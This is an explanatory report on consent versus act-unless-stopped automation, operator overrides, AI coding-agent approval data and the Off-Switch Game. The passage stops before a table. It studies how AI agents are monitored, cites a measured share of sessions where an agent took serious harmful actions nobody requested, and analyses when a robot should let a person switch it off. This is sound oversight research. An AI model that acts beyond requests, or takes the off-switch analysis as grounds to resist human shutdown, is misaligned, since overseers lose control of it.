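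A more direct way to address the lack of expectations is to ask for the operator's own choice before showing the computer's. An operator who has already entered A-C-D will notice at once that the computer has proposed something else. Tao and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Zana Buçinca and others in which people used AI advice more critically if it appeared after a delay or only when they asked for it.

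An experiment by José Kerstholt and Peter Passenier, which Gawron summarises, had a similar result with ship systems. Thirty maritime students dealt with faults using one of two aids. One diagnosed the problem by itself, while the other first required the student to enter values from the affected systems. Both gave the same advice, but students took more wrong actions with the fully automatic aid. Once the aids were gone, students who had been entering values also solved problems more systematically. Operators may therefore get some of the benefit of making a full diagnosis by entering readings, which is less work.

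Another approach is for the computer to make no proposal when it is unsure, so that people have to decide for themselves. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this with clinical cases. Withholding uncertain predictions reduced the harm from inaccurate predictions overall but increased false negatives, in which people miss a condition that the patient has. People may have taken the missing prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong. An operator who receives no proposal could similarly assume that no task is urgent, unless the screen explains that the computer could not decide.

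### Rejecting good proposals

In some settings, people reject good advice more often than they follow bad advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared the US Military Academy at West Point with the general public. People followed incorrect AI advice 9.0% of the time in one sample and 3.9% in the other. In both, they were significantly more likely to reject correct advice, which researchers call algorithm aversion. The rates of following incorrect advice are far below the 65% in the writing experiment. One possible reason is that participants apparently had their own answers before they saw the advice, since the researchers analysed whether they switched.

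How many points an operator loses by rejecting a good proposal can depend on how quickly they act. If the computer is right that C takes 4 minutes, an operator who rejects B-C-D loses only 2 points by switching to A-C-D in time, but loses 12 by hesitating until just after minute 0.

Air traffic controllers have even rejected their own solutions. *Strategic Conformance* (Westin, 2017) describes an experiment in which 16 experienced controllers had to keep simulated aircraft safely apart. Each controller first dealt with the same conflict four times without being told it was a repeat. The conflict later appeared again with advice that seemed to come from a computer but was either the controller's own earlier solution or a colleague's different but equally safe one.

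Controllers accepted their own solutions more often than their colleagues' and responded to them faster, but they still rejected their own in 25% of cases. *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance* (Westin, Borst and Hilburn, 2015) describes further experiments to find out why.

One possibility was that controllers were biased against computers. Researchers gave five experienced controllers advice and attributed it either to another controller or to automation. In questionnaires, the controllers slightly preferred the human adviser, but the label made no clear difference to their decisions. This is very weak evidence against such a bias, because most measures had usable data from only four of the five. Labels do affect judgements elsewhere. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025) cites experiments on German theses in which evaluators preferred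 texts labelled as human-written to identical texts labelled as AI-generated.

Another possibility was that controllers do not always solve the same conflict in the same way. Of 14 controllers and trainees, ten were consistent in all four repetitions and the other four in at least three. That makes at most 4 departures in 56 solutions, or 7%, too few to explain a rejection rate of 25%. But this count allowed several broad definitions of "the same way". Westin found that controllers were much less consistent in details such as whether to turn an aircraft left or right, and by how much. A controller might reject an earlier solution because a different turn seemed better this time.

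The instructions may have contributed too. In the follow-up experiments, the researchers told participants that the advice would always solve the conflict, though not necessarily in the best way, and encouraged them to look for alternatives they preferred. Some rejections may reflect this invitation more than distrust. Not every rejection was a mistake, because a conflict can have several safe solutions. Still, the 25% shows that designers cannot expect operators to accept all of a computer's advice, even if it copies the operator exactly.

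### Explanations and matching the operator's style

Explaining a proposal could reduce needless rejections. In *Designing situation displays to promote conformance* (2001), participants in a flight simulator had to detect possible collisions while landing on closely spaced parallel runways. Some displays showed clearly why an automatic alert had occurred, while others encouraged participants to judge the danger on a different basis. The display significantly affected how well participants detected collisions and how much they agreed with the alerts. An operator whose screen sorts tasks by deadline may likewise reject a good processing order that the computer based on points.

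Westin, Borst and Hilburn tested two displays with nine trainee controllers. For each selected aircraft, the simpler display showed which directions to avoid at the current speed, and the richer one showed which combinations of speed and direction would lead to a conflict. Trainees understood the richer display better, but it had little effect on whether they accepted the advice. With it, they made more use of speed changes to solve conflicts. This supports showing operators the limits they have to work within, such as the latest starting time for each task, because it helps them find a better option as well as judge the one suggested.

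Westin and colleagues point out that a well-designed explanation can increase trust and acceptance while hiding the computer's errors. For example, "B-C-D finishes every task on time" is clear and persuasive, but false. A more useful explanation would state its assumption, as in "C finishes exactly on time if it takes 4 minutes," so that the operator can compare it with what they know. Explanations can also improve qualities other than accuracy. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* found that they improved the fairness of parole decisions. Designers therefore need to decide what an explanation is for.

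Matching the operator's style has a similar problem. It made controllers faster and more willing to accept advice, and Westin suggests that it may be most useful when operators have not yet accepted a new system. But Westin warns that it can influence trust regardless of how reliable the system is. In the controller experiments all the advice was safe, so accepting more of it did no harm. If a computer learned its processing orders from an operator who habitually underestimates how long C takes, it would propose B-C-D, and that operator would be unlikely to notice the mistake.

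## Should the computer wait for approval or act unless stopped?

The computer should usually wait for approval when a wrong action would do serious harm and the operator has time to check first. Acting without approval can be better when delay would cause the harm or nobody could judge the proposal in time. Only a few small experiments have compared the two arrangements directly, and they favour waiting under some conditions but not others.

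Blended decision making uses management by consent, in which the computer waits for the operator's approval, whereas under management by exception the computer acts unless the operator stops it. The operator can veto the computer's decision under both arrangements. An attentive operator with plenty of time can get the same result either way, so the choice of arrangement matters mostly when the operator is distracted, overloaded or away.

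### When the operator does not respond

In the four-task example, the computer proposes B-C-D. That order earns 35 points if task C takes the assumed 4 minutes, but only 15 if it takes 5. Suppose the operator knows how long C will take and can stop or replace the order. The table shows the points earned if the operator responds before work is due to start, one minute late, or never.

| Operator responds | Computer right: consent | Computer right: exception | Computer wrong: consent | Computer wrong: exception |
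|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before minute 0 | 35 | 35 | 33 | 33 |
| At minute 1 | 23 | 35 | 23 | 23 |
| Never | 0 | 35 | 0 | 15 |

Management by exception never does worse here, because even a poor order earns some points and starting the wrong task breaks nothing. Consent is useful when a wrong action is worse than no action. If the wrong order also ruined equipment worth 100 points, an operator who never responded would finish with 0 points under consent and −85 under exception. Exception would still score higher on average if the computer were right more than about 71% of the time, or more than about 99.7% if the damage were 10,000 points.

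It is also easier to notice when an operator isn't responding under consent, because the queue stalls until someone approves the next order. Under exception, the work looks the same whether the operator has checked the order and agreed with it or has left the room.

Overload has a different effect from absence. Suppose the computer makes six proposals a minute and the operator needs 12 seconds to check each one, which is enough time for five. If the computer must wait for approval, the backlog grows by one proposal a minute. After ten minutes, a new proposal waits two minutes to be checked, by which time it may be out of date. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, warn that waiting times like these could cause a system to fail when one person controls several drones. If the computer acts unless stopped, no backlog forms,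 but one proposal in six goes ahead unchecked.

This comparison assumes that operators check everything they approve. But an overloaded operator can clear the backlog in seconds by pressing "accept" repeatedly. Errors then also get through when the computer waits for approval, and the system records each one as approved.

### What airline pilots prefer

Olson and Sarter also surveyed 206 airline pilots about consent, exception and full automation. The pilots strongly preferred consent and most often gave control as their reason.

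The pilots' preference shifted towards management by exception when time pressure or workload was high, or when the task was not critical. The last condition makes sense because an unchecked error in a minor task does little harm. The other two are harder to justify, because a busy pilot has less time to approve actions but also less time to notice one that needs stopping. Pilots who prefer exception then may be accepting that they will check less.

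Most of the pilots (78.2%) said that automation had surprised them. Many also said that overriding it was too easy, too difficult, or both. Both can be true of the same aircraft if a pilot can disconnect a system by accident but needs many steps to correct it deliberately.

The survey is good evidence of what pilots want but provides little evidence about which arrangement is safer. In Olson and Sarter's simulator study, pilots still approved many actions they should have stopped, even though the computer needed their consent before acting.

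### Too early or too late

Management by exception leaves the operator to decide when to step in. In *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, Dekker and Woods (1999) studied this decision using proposals for a future air traffic system in which pilots would choose their own routes and keep their own distance from other aircraft, and controllers would step in only when something went wrong.

Because no such system existed, the researchers staged incidents that could happen in it, such as thunderstorms, a loss of cabin pressure and a radio failure. For the radio failure, they brought together four working controllers who averaged almost 14 years' experience, an airline dispatcher and a pilot. The group had a still picture of a future radar screen, mock pages from a future rulebook and no firm time limit.

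In the incident, two streams of traffic were about to cross. One aircraft reported that it was starting to climb, and then its radio and altitude reporting failed. Nobody could tell how high it was, or whether it would land at the nearest suitable airport or continue to its home base.

The controllers considered progressively weaker responses:

- Taking control of all the incoming aircraft would have caused "a mad scramble", as one controller put it.
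- If every pilot had to announce each manoeuvre in advance, the messages would overwhelm a controller who was already busy.
- Controlling only the aircraft at the front could make things worse, because nobody would know what those behind them were going to do.
- A general warning would not help much, because the controllers could not say where the silent aircraft was going.

Finally, one of them asked whether they had to do anything. They never agreed on when to step in, how many aircraft to control or how much authority to take from the pilots.

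Dekker and Woods call this a double bind. A controller who steps in early has little evidence to justify the disruption and has to restrict many aircraft, because it is not yet clear which ones are in danger. Waiting gives the controller more information but less time, and means taking over a situation that has already deteriorated. The group had as long as they wanted to talk, so their difficulty did not come from time pressure.

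Experience may not teach controllers when to step in. If a controller steps in early and nothing goes wrong, nobody can tell whether the intervention was necessary. Dekker and Woods suggest that controllers might therefore drift back towards waiting, until a close call frightens them into acting early again.

An alarm to warn the operator is difficult to time. If it sounds early, it will often interrupt the operator for problems that would have resolved themselves, and if it sounds late, the operator has to take over in the middle of a crisis. Dekker and Woods recommend that the machine instead show continuously how hard it is working to stay on target. For a processing order, the display could show task C's spare time shrinking from 60 seconds to 40 and then 20, so that the operator can look into the cause before the deadline is at risk.

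This evidence comes from a discussion among six people who were supervising pilots rather than a computer, and the researchers did not run the same incident under consent. Consent would remove part of the dilemma, because the computer requests approval at a fixed moment, before anything has started. But the same problem returns once the operator has approved a long processing order. If the third of twenty tasks runs slowly, the operator has to decide whether to interrupt the order or trust it to catch up.

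### Experiments with several drones

Researchers have compared consent and exception most directly in simulations where one person supervises several drones. McCarley and Wickens summarise the main experiments in *Human Factors Implications of UAVs in the National Airspace*.

In 2002, Ruff, Narayanan and Draper had people supervise one, two or four drones that flew preset routes. Each mission had three enemy targets and one friendly one, all at unknown locations. People handled events without help, with an aid that waited for their consent, or with an aid that acted unless they stopped it. The aid was right either 100% or 95% of the time.

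| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Enemy targets destroyed per missile fired | Highest under consent; similar under exception and manual control |
| Noticing the aid's false alarms, at 95% reliability | More likely under consent than under exception |
| People's ratings of their own situation awareness | Highest under consent; especially low under exception at 95% reliability |
| Workload, when people compared the conditions | Highest under manual control; higher under consent than under exception if the aid was imperfect |

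This is the strongest experimental support for requiring consent. The aid was wrong one time in twenty, which is a realistic test, and people noticed its false alarms more often when it needed their approval to act. Requiring approval also gave them more work, and workload on the NASA-TLX rose with the number of drones under both consent and manual control.

The measure of success favours caution, though. Someone who destroys all three enemy targets with four missiles scores 0.75, while someone who destroys one target with one missile and never finds the others scores 1. The score rises when someone refuses a bad shot but does not fall when they are too slow to take a good one. It therefore reflects the main benefit of consent but leaves out much of its main drawback.

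Ruff and four colleagues published two follow-up experiments in 2004. In the first, people supervised two or four drones. The computer suggested which objects in the drones' images were targets and proposed new routes. Under management by exception, it acted on its suggestions unless the operator stopped it within 40 seconds for images or 15 seconds for routes.

This time, there was no consistent difference between consent and exception. People under exception often carried out the computer's recommendation themselves before the time ran out, so they worked much as they would have under consent. With four drones, they were busier and let the time run out more often than with two.

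The second follow-up used four drones and shorter time limits, which were either 15 or 40 seconds for images and either 10 or 15 seconds for routes. With the shorter of these limits, people under exception worked faster, but they reported a higher workload and did worse on both tasks. The computer also acted by itself more often.

"Management by exception" therefore works very differently depending on the time limit. If people need 8 seconds to judge a route, a 40-second limit is nearly the same for them as management by consent. A 10-second limit makes them hurry, and with a 3-second limit the computer effectively decides alone. A designer who chooses management by exception also has to measure how long a proper check takes, including when several proposals arrive together.

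Cummings and Mitchell, in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, tested a task closer to choosing a processing order. Twelve people, most of them students or military personnel, each supervised four drones with a schedule of targets to strike at set times. During a session, either 7 or 13 unexpected events forced them to change the plan. Three people used each of four versions of the software:

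- a table of the schedule;
- a colour-coded timeline;
- a timeline that also predicted busy periods and recommended changes;
- a timeline with a computer that armed and fired the weapons itself, after giving the operator up to 30 seconds to veto each action.

With 13 events, people whose software recommended changes did worst, and the other three groups did not differ significantly. Cummings and Mitchell treat the recommending version as the closest match to management by consent and contrast their result with that of Ruff and colleagues. But operators using that version still had to arm and fire the weapons themselves, so the software was closer to an adviser than to a computer that acts once approved. They did poorly largely because they requested too many delays to spread out their future workload, which gave them more to do at the time. The experiment is therefore weak evidence against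 management by consent.

In Cummings and Mitchell's study, commanders sometimes cancelled a target by chat message. The computer did not account for these exceptions, so the operator had to remember the message and veto the shot. Operators with the veto version scored highest on questions about what was happening, although the difference between groups fell short of the usual threshold for significance. But they also hit more cancelled targets than the groups with the plain timeline or the recommendations. Cummings and Mitchell see this as a sign of automation bias.

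The numbers are too small to be conclusive. All twelve people together hit only eight cancelled targets, seven of them in the busier sessions. The differences between versions were not significant, and the people with the plain table, who fired every weapon themselves, also made more of these errors than the two middle groups. Still, the example shows that under exception, knowing a target is off the list helps only if the operator connects that knowledge with a veto box that disappears within 30 seconds. Cummings and Mitchell conclude that exception may be unsuitable for releasing weapons but reasonable for tasks such as reconnaissance, where a mistake does less harm.

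### When waiting is the more dangerous choice

Toshiyuki Inagaki, a Japanese systems engineer, has argued that a computer should sometimes act without waiting for a person. One of his examples is an engine failure during take-off. The aircraft can stop on the runway only up to a certain speed, and above that speed it has to take off. If an engine fails well below the limit, the pilot has time to judge whether the warning is real and decide what to do. If it fails just before the limit, even a brief hesitation can cause the aircraft to overrun the runway when it could have stopped safely.

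Inagaki used a mathematical model to compare the expected harm of leaving this decision to the pilot or to the computer. The better choice depended on the circumstances, including how much time was left. Inagaki therefore rejected the rule that a human must always have the final say and proposed that authority should move between human and computer as the situation changes. *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* (Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo, 2007) cites Inagaki among the researchers who see such adaptive automation as a solution to the problems of a fixed division of work. Inagaki also described a level between a veto and a report afterwards, at which the computer announces what it is doing as it acts. The person cannot stop the action in time but knows what caused it.

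A simplified version of the reasoning shows what the decision depends on. Waiting for approval is worthwhile if

chance that the computer is wrong × chance that the operator catches it in time × loss avoided > cost of waiting

Suppose the computer is wrong 5% of the time, the operator catches 30% of its errors, and each catch saves 100 points. Asking for approval then gains an average of 0.05 × 0.3 × 100 = 1.5 points per decision, which justifies a delay that loses 1 point but not one that loses 12. If each catch saves 10,000 points, asking gains an average of 150 points and easily justifies the longer delay. This calculation leaves out the good proposals that operators reject, which would make waiting less attractive.

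Time pressure weakens the case for waiting for approval, because the operator catches fewer errors and each second of delay does more harm. For example, a car that waited for its driver to approve emergency braking would brake too late to be useful.

Parasuraman and colleagues put more weight on how reliable the computer is. They recommend automating decisions only to a moderate level, with the human making the final choice, unless the designers can guarantee near-perfect reliability, which they rarely can. One of their reasons is an experiment in which people chose friendly units to engage enemy units. When the computer's recommendations were right, people decided faster and more accurately. When the recommendations were wrong, people's accuracy fell sharply, and the drop was larger with a computer that was right 80% of the time than with one that was right 60%.

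But the person made the final choice in that experiment too, so leaving the decision to a human does not remove the danger. Parasuraman and colleagues' recommendation conflicts most clearly with Inagaki's argument when the computer is imperfect and there is almost no time to decide. Requiring a person's approval may then add delay without catching many errors.

The Patriot, an American air defence missile system, shows how difficult such a case can be. Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan write in *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations* that it has two modes. In the first, an operator must approve each launch, and in the second, the operator has about 15 seconds to reject the computer's decision. Crews typically left it in the second mode. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot missile shot down a British Tornado, and on 2 April another shot down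 a US Navy F/A-18. Between these incidents, an American F-16 pilot fired at a Patriot battery whose radar was targeting the F-16.

Cummings and colleagues link the incidents to problems with the automatic mode. The radar could show false targets when several batteries were close together. Operators had a veto, but 15 seconds was too short to identify false targets or to check by other means whether an aircraft was friendly.

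Requiring approval would have given the crews more time but not better information, so an operator who believed a false target on the screen would probably have approved the launch. Waiting could also have been fatal if the target had been a real missile. The case supports Inagaki's point that nominally leaving a decision to a human does little good without time to make it. It also shows the weakness of letting the computer act unless stopped, because an operator who has no time to approve an action also has no time to correct the computer.

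### AI agents that ask before acting

The same choice arises with AI agents, which make far more decisions. These systems carry out tasks by using tools, for example to edit files and run commands. Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, originally asked its user by default to approve each action. The user could approve, refuse or tell it to do something else, which is close to blended decision making. Users could also turn approvals off and interrupt the agent when they saw a problem.

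Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows how people moved between these arrangements. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of them. Among users with around 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Interruptions also became more common. Users with about 10 sessions interrupted 5% of turns, and more experienced users about 9%. (A turn is one stretch of work, from when the agent starts until it stops.)

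Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise the agent as they gain experience, from checking each action in advance to letting it work and stepping in when necessary. The Decoder, a technology news site, emphasized how small the change was, reporting that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". Both descriptions fit the data, since the interruption rate nearly doubled but more than 90% of turns still ran without an interruption.

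The reasons for interrupting suggest that some of this is real supervision. In 32% of interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or corrections. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In 7%, users had received enough help to continue by themselves.

These figures do not measure how well people supervise the agent, because nobody counted the turns that users should have interrupted. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. The typical turn lasts about 45 seconds, so a user who looks away may miss the chance to step in. In early January 2026, about one turn in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes, which is a long time to watch closely. Anthropic also used an AI model to classify the reasons for interruptions. The data cover one product used mostly for software, where people can often test the result before relying on it.

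In August 2026, Anthropic announced that its Claude Code agent would stop asking users for every approval by default on most subscription plans. Instead, a separate automatic check would review each action, allowing safe ones and blocking risky ones. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives the company's reasons, the first being that users approved 97% of the agent's permission requests.

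That figure alone doesn't show that people were careless. If only one request in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of requests. A user who rejects 3% may be catching every dangerous request, or may be rejecting only harmless ones.

Measuring the quality of review requires knowing which requests are dangerous. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for what they believed was an ordinary coding study and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected only 13.6% of these commands. They rejected about 17% of those that appeared early in a session but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests. The automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands.

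Anthropic also counted the commands that only the testers or only the automatic check stopped. The other two numbers in this table come from subtraction.

| | Automatic check blocked it | Automatic check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

People caught 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the automatic check missed, or about 5%. Asking for human approval as well would have raised the total caught from 937 to 943. In this test, human approval added almost nothing to a good automatic check and interrupted people constantly.

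The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if a command deleted something, so people protecting their own files may do better. Anthropic also sells the product and benefits if the agent can work longer without stopping. But low stakes alone don't easily explain the drop from 17% to 5% within a session, since the stakes were just as low at the start. The drop fits the older finding that people check a machine less after a long run of good results.

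Anthropic's comparison of real sessions is less convincing. Among sessions its safety systems had flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automatic check. But users chose their own settings, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so they do not show how common such harm is overall.

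Users rejected 39% of the agent's plans when asked to approve them as a whole, compared with 3% of its requests for single actions. This is encouraging for blended decision making, because a processing order is much more like a plan than a single command. The rejections show that people are willing to disagree with an agent when it asks them only occasionally and the question is about what they want. They do not prove that people found errors, because a user may send back a sound plan to add a preference. These results favour asking the operator once about the whole sequence over asking again before each task.

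The new default combines the two arrangements. Most actions go ahead unless the user interrupts. When the check blocks an action, the agent looks for another way or asks the user, and after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, it returns to manual approvals. Users therefore see fewer requests, and each one is more likely to matter. But they aren't asked about dangerous actions that the check misclassifies as safe, as it did with 11% of the planted commands. For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves.

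## When does the power to override improve the result?

The power to override improves the result when the benefit of correcting the computer's errors outweighs the harm of overriding its good choices and the effort of checking. This depends on the computer as well as the operator, so the same person can improve one program's results but worsen those of a better program.

### Counting gains and losses

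A simple model needs six quantities:

- p is the chance that the computer's choice is wrong.
- h is the chance that the operator overrides a wrong choice.
- f is the chance that the operator overrides a right choice.
- G is the average gain from overriding a wrong choice.
- L is the average loss from overriding a right one.
- c is the cost of checking.

Compared with letting the computer decide alone, the operator then adds

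net gain per decision = p·h·G − (1 − p)·f·L − c

Suppose the operator overrides 60% of the computer's wrong choices and 10% of its right ones. An override gains 10 points if the computer was wrong and loses 10 if it was right, and checking doesn't affect the score. If the computer is wrong 20% of the time, the operator adds 0.4 points per decision on average, but if it is wrong 10% of the time, the operator loses 0.3. The break-even point is an error rate of one in seven, or about 14%.

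| Per 100 decisions | Computer wrong 20% of the time | Computer wrong 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong choices corrected | 12 of 20 | 6 of 10 |
| Right choices spoiled | 8 of 80 | 9 of 90 |
| Net gain from overrides | +40 points | −30 points |

The better computer leaves the operator fewer errors to correct and more right choices to override by mistake, but it still improves the combined result. If a right choice earns 10 points and a wrong one earns nothing, the operator earns 870 points per 100 decisions with the better computer and 840 with the worse one. The better computer would earn 900 without the operator, so the power to override lowers its result by 30 points.

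Operators may also behave differently with a more reliable computer. They tend to check it less, which lowers h, but they may reject fewer good choices, which lowers f. If both halve, the break-even point stays at one in seven, because when checking is free it depends only on the ratio of h·G to f·L.

The values of G and L can matter more than the error rate. In the four-task example, replacing B-C-D with A-C-D in time gains 18 points if task C takes 5 minutes and loses 2 if it takes 4. With h and f unchanged, the override is then worthwhile if the computer is wrong more than about 1.8% of the time. When the second-best option is good, overriding can improve the overall result even if the operator is wrong fairly often.

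### What a queue adds to the cost

Checking one proposal can delay every task that is waiting. Suppose ten tasks are waiting and each loses 0.01 points per second. A five-second check then lowers the total by 0.5 points, which turns the gain of 0.4 points in the first example into a loss of 0.1. The break-even error rate rises from 14% to about 21%.

With deadlines, the cost can jump suddenly. In the four-task example, approving a correct B-C-D one minute late costs 12 points.

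Proposals may also have to wait for the operator. In a standard queueing model with random arrivals and widely varying checking times, the average wait is the average checking time multiplied by the ratio of the operator's busy time to free time. If a check takes 10 seconds on average, a proposal waits an average of 10 seconds when the operator is busy half the time and 90 seconds when the operator is busy 90% of the time. The delay can therefore outweigh the benefit of checking well before the operator is overloaded.

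### How suspicious should the operator be?

An operator who objects at the slightest doubt corrects more errors but also spoils more good choices, so h and f rise together. Signal detection theory, a framework for studying how people pick out a signal from noise, describes this trade-off. In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) propose using it to study how well people detect inaccurate and unfair AI outputs.

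In a simple model, each proposal looks more or less suspicious to the operator, who overrides it if the suspicion passes a threshold. Wrong proposals look more suspicious on average, but some look less suspicious than some right ones. Sensitivity (d′) is the difference between the average suspicion for wrong proposals and for right ones, in standard deviations. If suspicion is normally distributed with the same spread for both kinds of proposal, an operator who overrides 60% of wrong proposals and 10% of right ones has a d′ of about 1.5. Better information can raise d′, while changing the threshold only reduces one kind of error by increasing the other.

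*Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives* (Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues, 2015) explains how to calculate the value of a threshold. For overrides, the calculation covers four possible results: the operator corrects an error, misses an error, spoils a good choice or leaves a good choice alone. The expected value is the sum of each result's value multiplied by its probability. Subtracting the expected value of the computer working alone gives the net-gain formula without c.

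The best rule is to override a proposal if its level of suspicion is at least

(1 − p)·L ÷ (p·G)

times as likely with a wrong choice as with a right one. When gains and losses are equal, this ratio is 4 if the computer is wrong 20% of the time and 9 if it is wrong 10% of the time. The operator therefore needs stronger evidence to override a better computer. The table shows the effect for the same operator, with a d′ of about 1.5 and free checking.

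| Situation | Wrong choices overridden | Right choices overridden | Net gain per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.2, G = L = 10, original threshold | 60% | 10% | +0.40 |
| p = 0.2, G = L = 10, best threshold | 45% | 5% | +0.51 |
| p = 0.1, G = L = 10, original threshold | 60% | 10% | −0.30 |
| p = 0.1, G = L = 10, best threshold | 25% | 1% | +0.13 |
| p = 0.1, G = 18, L = 2, best threshold | 78% | 22% | +1.00 |

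The operator who harmed the better computer's results could have improved them slightly by objecting less often. If checking does not itself reduce the result, an operator with the best threshold can never lower the average, because never overriding is one of the available thresholds. But the gain here is only 0.13 points, so even a short delay from checking could cancel it. In the last row, a needless override does little harm, so the operator should object much more readily.

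In practice, people do not easily adjust their thresholds to the gains and losses at stake, according to Lynn and colleagues. Other evidence suggests that many people are bad at judging when to object. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) reviews studies in which people usually departed from algorithms in the wrong cases. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* that 90% of judges making bail decisions did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the other 10% did better.

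In *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, Wiczorek and Meyer (2019) tested what happens when the computer is clearly better or clearly worse than the person. Eighty students judged from the lengths of bars in a picture whether a product was faulty, gaining 10 points for a correct decision and losing 10 for a wrong one. Half the students had a computer adviser that was right 90% of the time, and the other half had one that was right 70% of the time. Half of each group learned after every decision whether they had been right.

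| Who decided | Sensitivity (d′) | Approximate share correct |
|---|---|---|
| Students alone | 1.8 | 82% |
| Better adviser alone | 2.6 | 90% |
| Students with better adviser, no feedback | 2.0 | 84% |
| Students with better adviser and feedback | 2.5 | 89% |
| Poorer adviser alone | 1.05 | 70% |
| Students with poorer adviser, with or without feedback | 1.6 | 79% |

The shares for the students are converted from d′, assuming an even threshold. Without feedback, students with the better adviser did not do significantly better than students alone, although they could have been right 90% of the time by always following it. Students with the poorer adviser would have done better to ignore it. The computer only gave advice, so the experiment does not test blended decision making directly, but it shows that a person with the final say can lose most of the benefit of a better computer.

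Wiczorek and Meyer first suspected overconfidence, but students' confidence in their own decisions did not predict how much they used the adviser. They now think it more likely that students felt they had to contribute because the task was theirs. If so, telling operators that their job includes leaving good choices alone might help more than making them less confident.

Sometimes operators can make only a limited number of overrides, for example because each one uses a scarce resource. *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) models a caseworker who normally gives housing to the most vulnerable household but can sometimes choose one that would benefit more. The best rule is to override only if the gain is at least as large as the expected value of saving the override for later.

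Suppose a caseworker has one override left and two decisions to make. If half of all decisions offer a gain of 10 points and the rest offer none, saving the override is worth 5 points on average, so the caseworker should take a gain of 10 immediately. Now suppose 45% of decisions offer a gain of 2 points, 5% offer 82, and the rest offer none. Saving the override is still worth 5 points on average, but the caseworker should pass up a gain of 2 in the hope of 82. The possibility of a rare but very large gain can therefore make it better to save the override than to use it on a small one. Pokharel and colleagues also prove that multiplying all the gains by the same number does not change how often the caseworker should override.

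### When should a machine let a person stop it?

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, looked at the same problem from the machine's side. A robot is designed to serve a person but is uncertain of U, the value of an action to that person. Switching the robot off is worth 0. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to permit it or switch the robot off.

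If the person knows U and always chooses correctly, waiting is never worse on average than acting or switching off:

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

E means the average over everything the robot considers possible. The inequality holds because the person permits the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative, so for every possible U, the result is at least as good as both always acting and never acting.

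For example, suppose a robot's action has an 80% chance of being worth 10 points and a 20% chance of being worth −20. Acting at once is worth 4 points on average, and switching off is worth 0. Waiting for a person to decide is worth 8, because the person allows the good actions and stops the bad ones. If the action were certain to be worth 10, waiting would gain nothing.

This result depends on the person being right. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch, because the car has fairly clear information about what it should do and the toddler is unlikely to recognise a real problem. In the extreme case where the robot knows U exactly, waiting for the person is worse than choosing the best action directly if there is any chance that the person will make a mistake.

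For less extreme cases, they derive a formula that assumes the robot's belief about U follows a normal distribution with average μ and standard deviation σ:

gain from waiting = σ²·R − |μ|·C

R is how quickly, on average, the person becomes more likely to permit the action as U rises. C is the chance that the person reverses the robot's best guess. The first term is larger when the robot is uncertain and the person responds to the action's real value. The second term is what the robot would lose if the person intervened at random.

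Suppose the robot expects an action to be worth 3 points, with a standard deviation of 4. The person permits the action if it looks worthwhile, but misjudges its value by a random error with a standard deviation of 3. The person then stops the action 27% of the time, and waiting for approval gains about 0.24 points on average compared with acting immediately. If a better robot also expects 3 points but its estimate has a standard deviation of only 1, the same person stops the action 17% of the time, and waiting loses about 0.43 points. As in the net-gain formula, the person's mistakes matter more when the robot has less to learn from the person.

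*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any belief the robot might hold and any pattern of human error. The robot's best move then depends on only five statistics.

An off switch only lets the operator veto the computer's choice, but in blended decision making the operator can also replace it. The alternative to U is then the value of another processing order instead of 0. The same inequality applies if the operator always picks the better of the two. The game also leaves out the cost of waiting, c, so a real system should defer to the operator only if the expected gain is larger than c.

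Making the machine as uncertain as possible does not solve the problem. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a robot that was more uncertain than the evidence justified deferred more readily but produced less value. The loss was greater when the robot had more actions to choose from, which is a concern here because there are so many possible processing orders.

### How authority changes effort

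So far, h and f have been fixed features of the operator, but people may work harder to find errors if the decision is theirs. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) models an employer who can give the final decision to a worker or to an AI. The worker can put in effort to find out which options are good. The AI finds out with a fixed probability and always recommends the employer's favourite, but the worker may prefer a different option. Whoever has authority follows the other's recommendation if they have found nothing themselves.

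The worker gains less from effort when the AI has authority, because the worker's findings are useless whenever the AI has also found an answer. A worker with authority can still choose the option they prefer. The model therefore predicts that workers make more effort when they have authority, and that effort falls as the AI improves, which Athey and colleagues call falling "asleep at the wheel".

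An example using the paper's equations shows when this matters. The employer earns 10 points from its favourite option and 9 from the worker's. The worker values the employer's favourite half as much as their own, and each extra bit of effort is a greater burden than the last. The first column of the table gives the chance that the AI finds the options' values.

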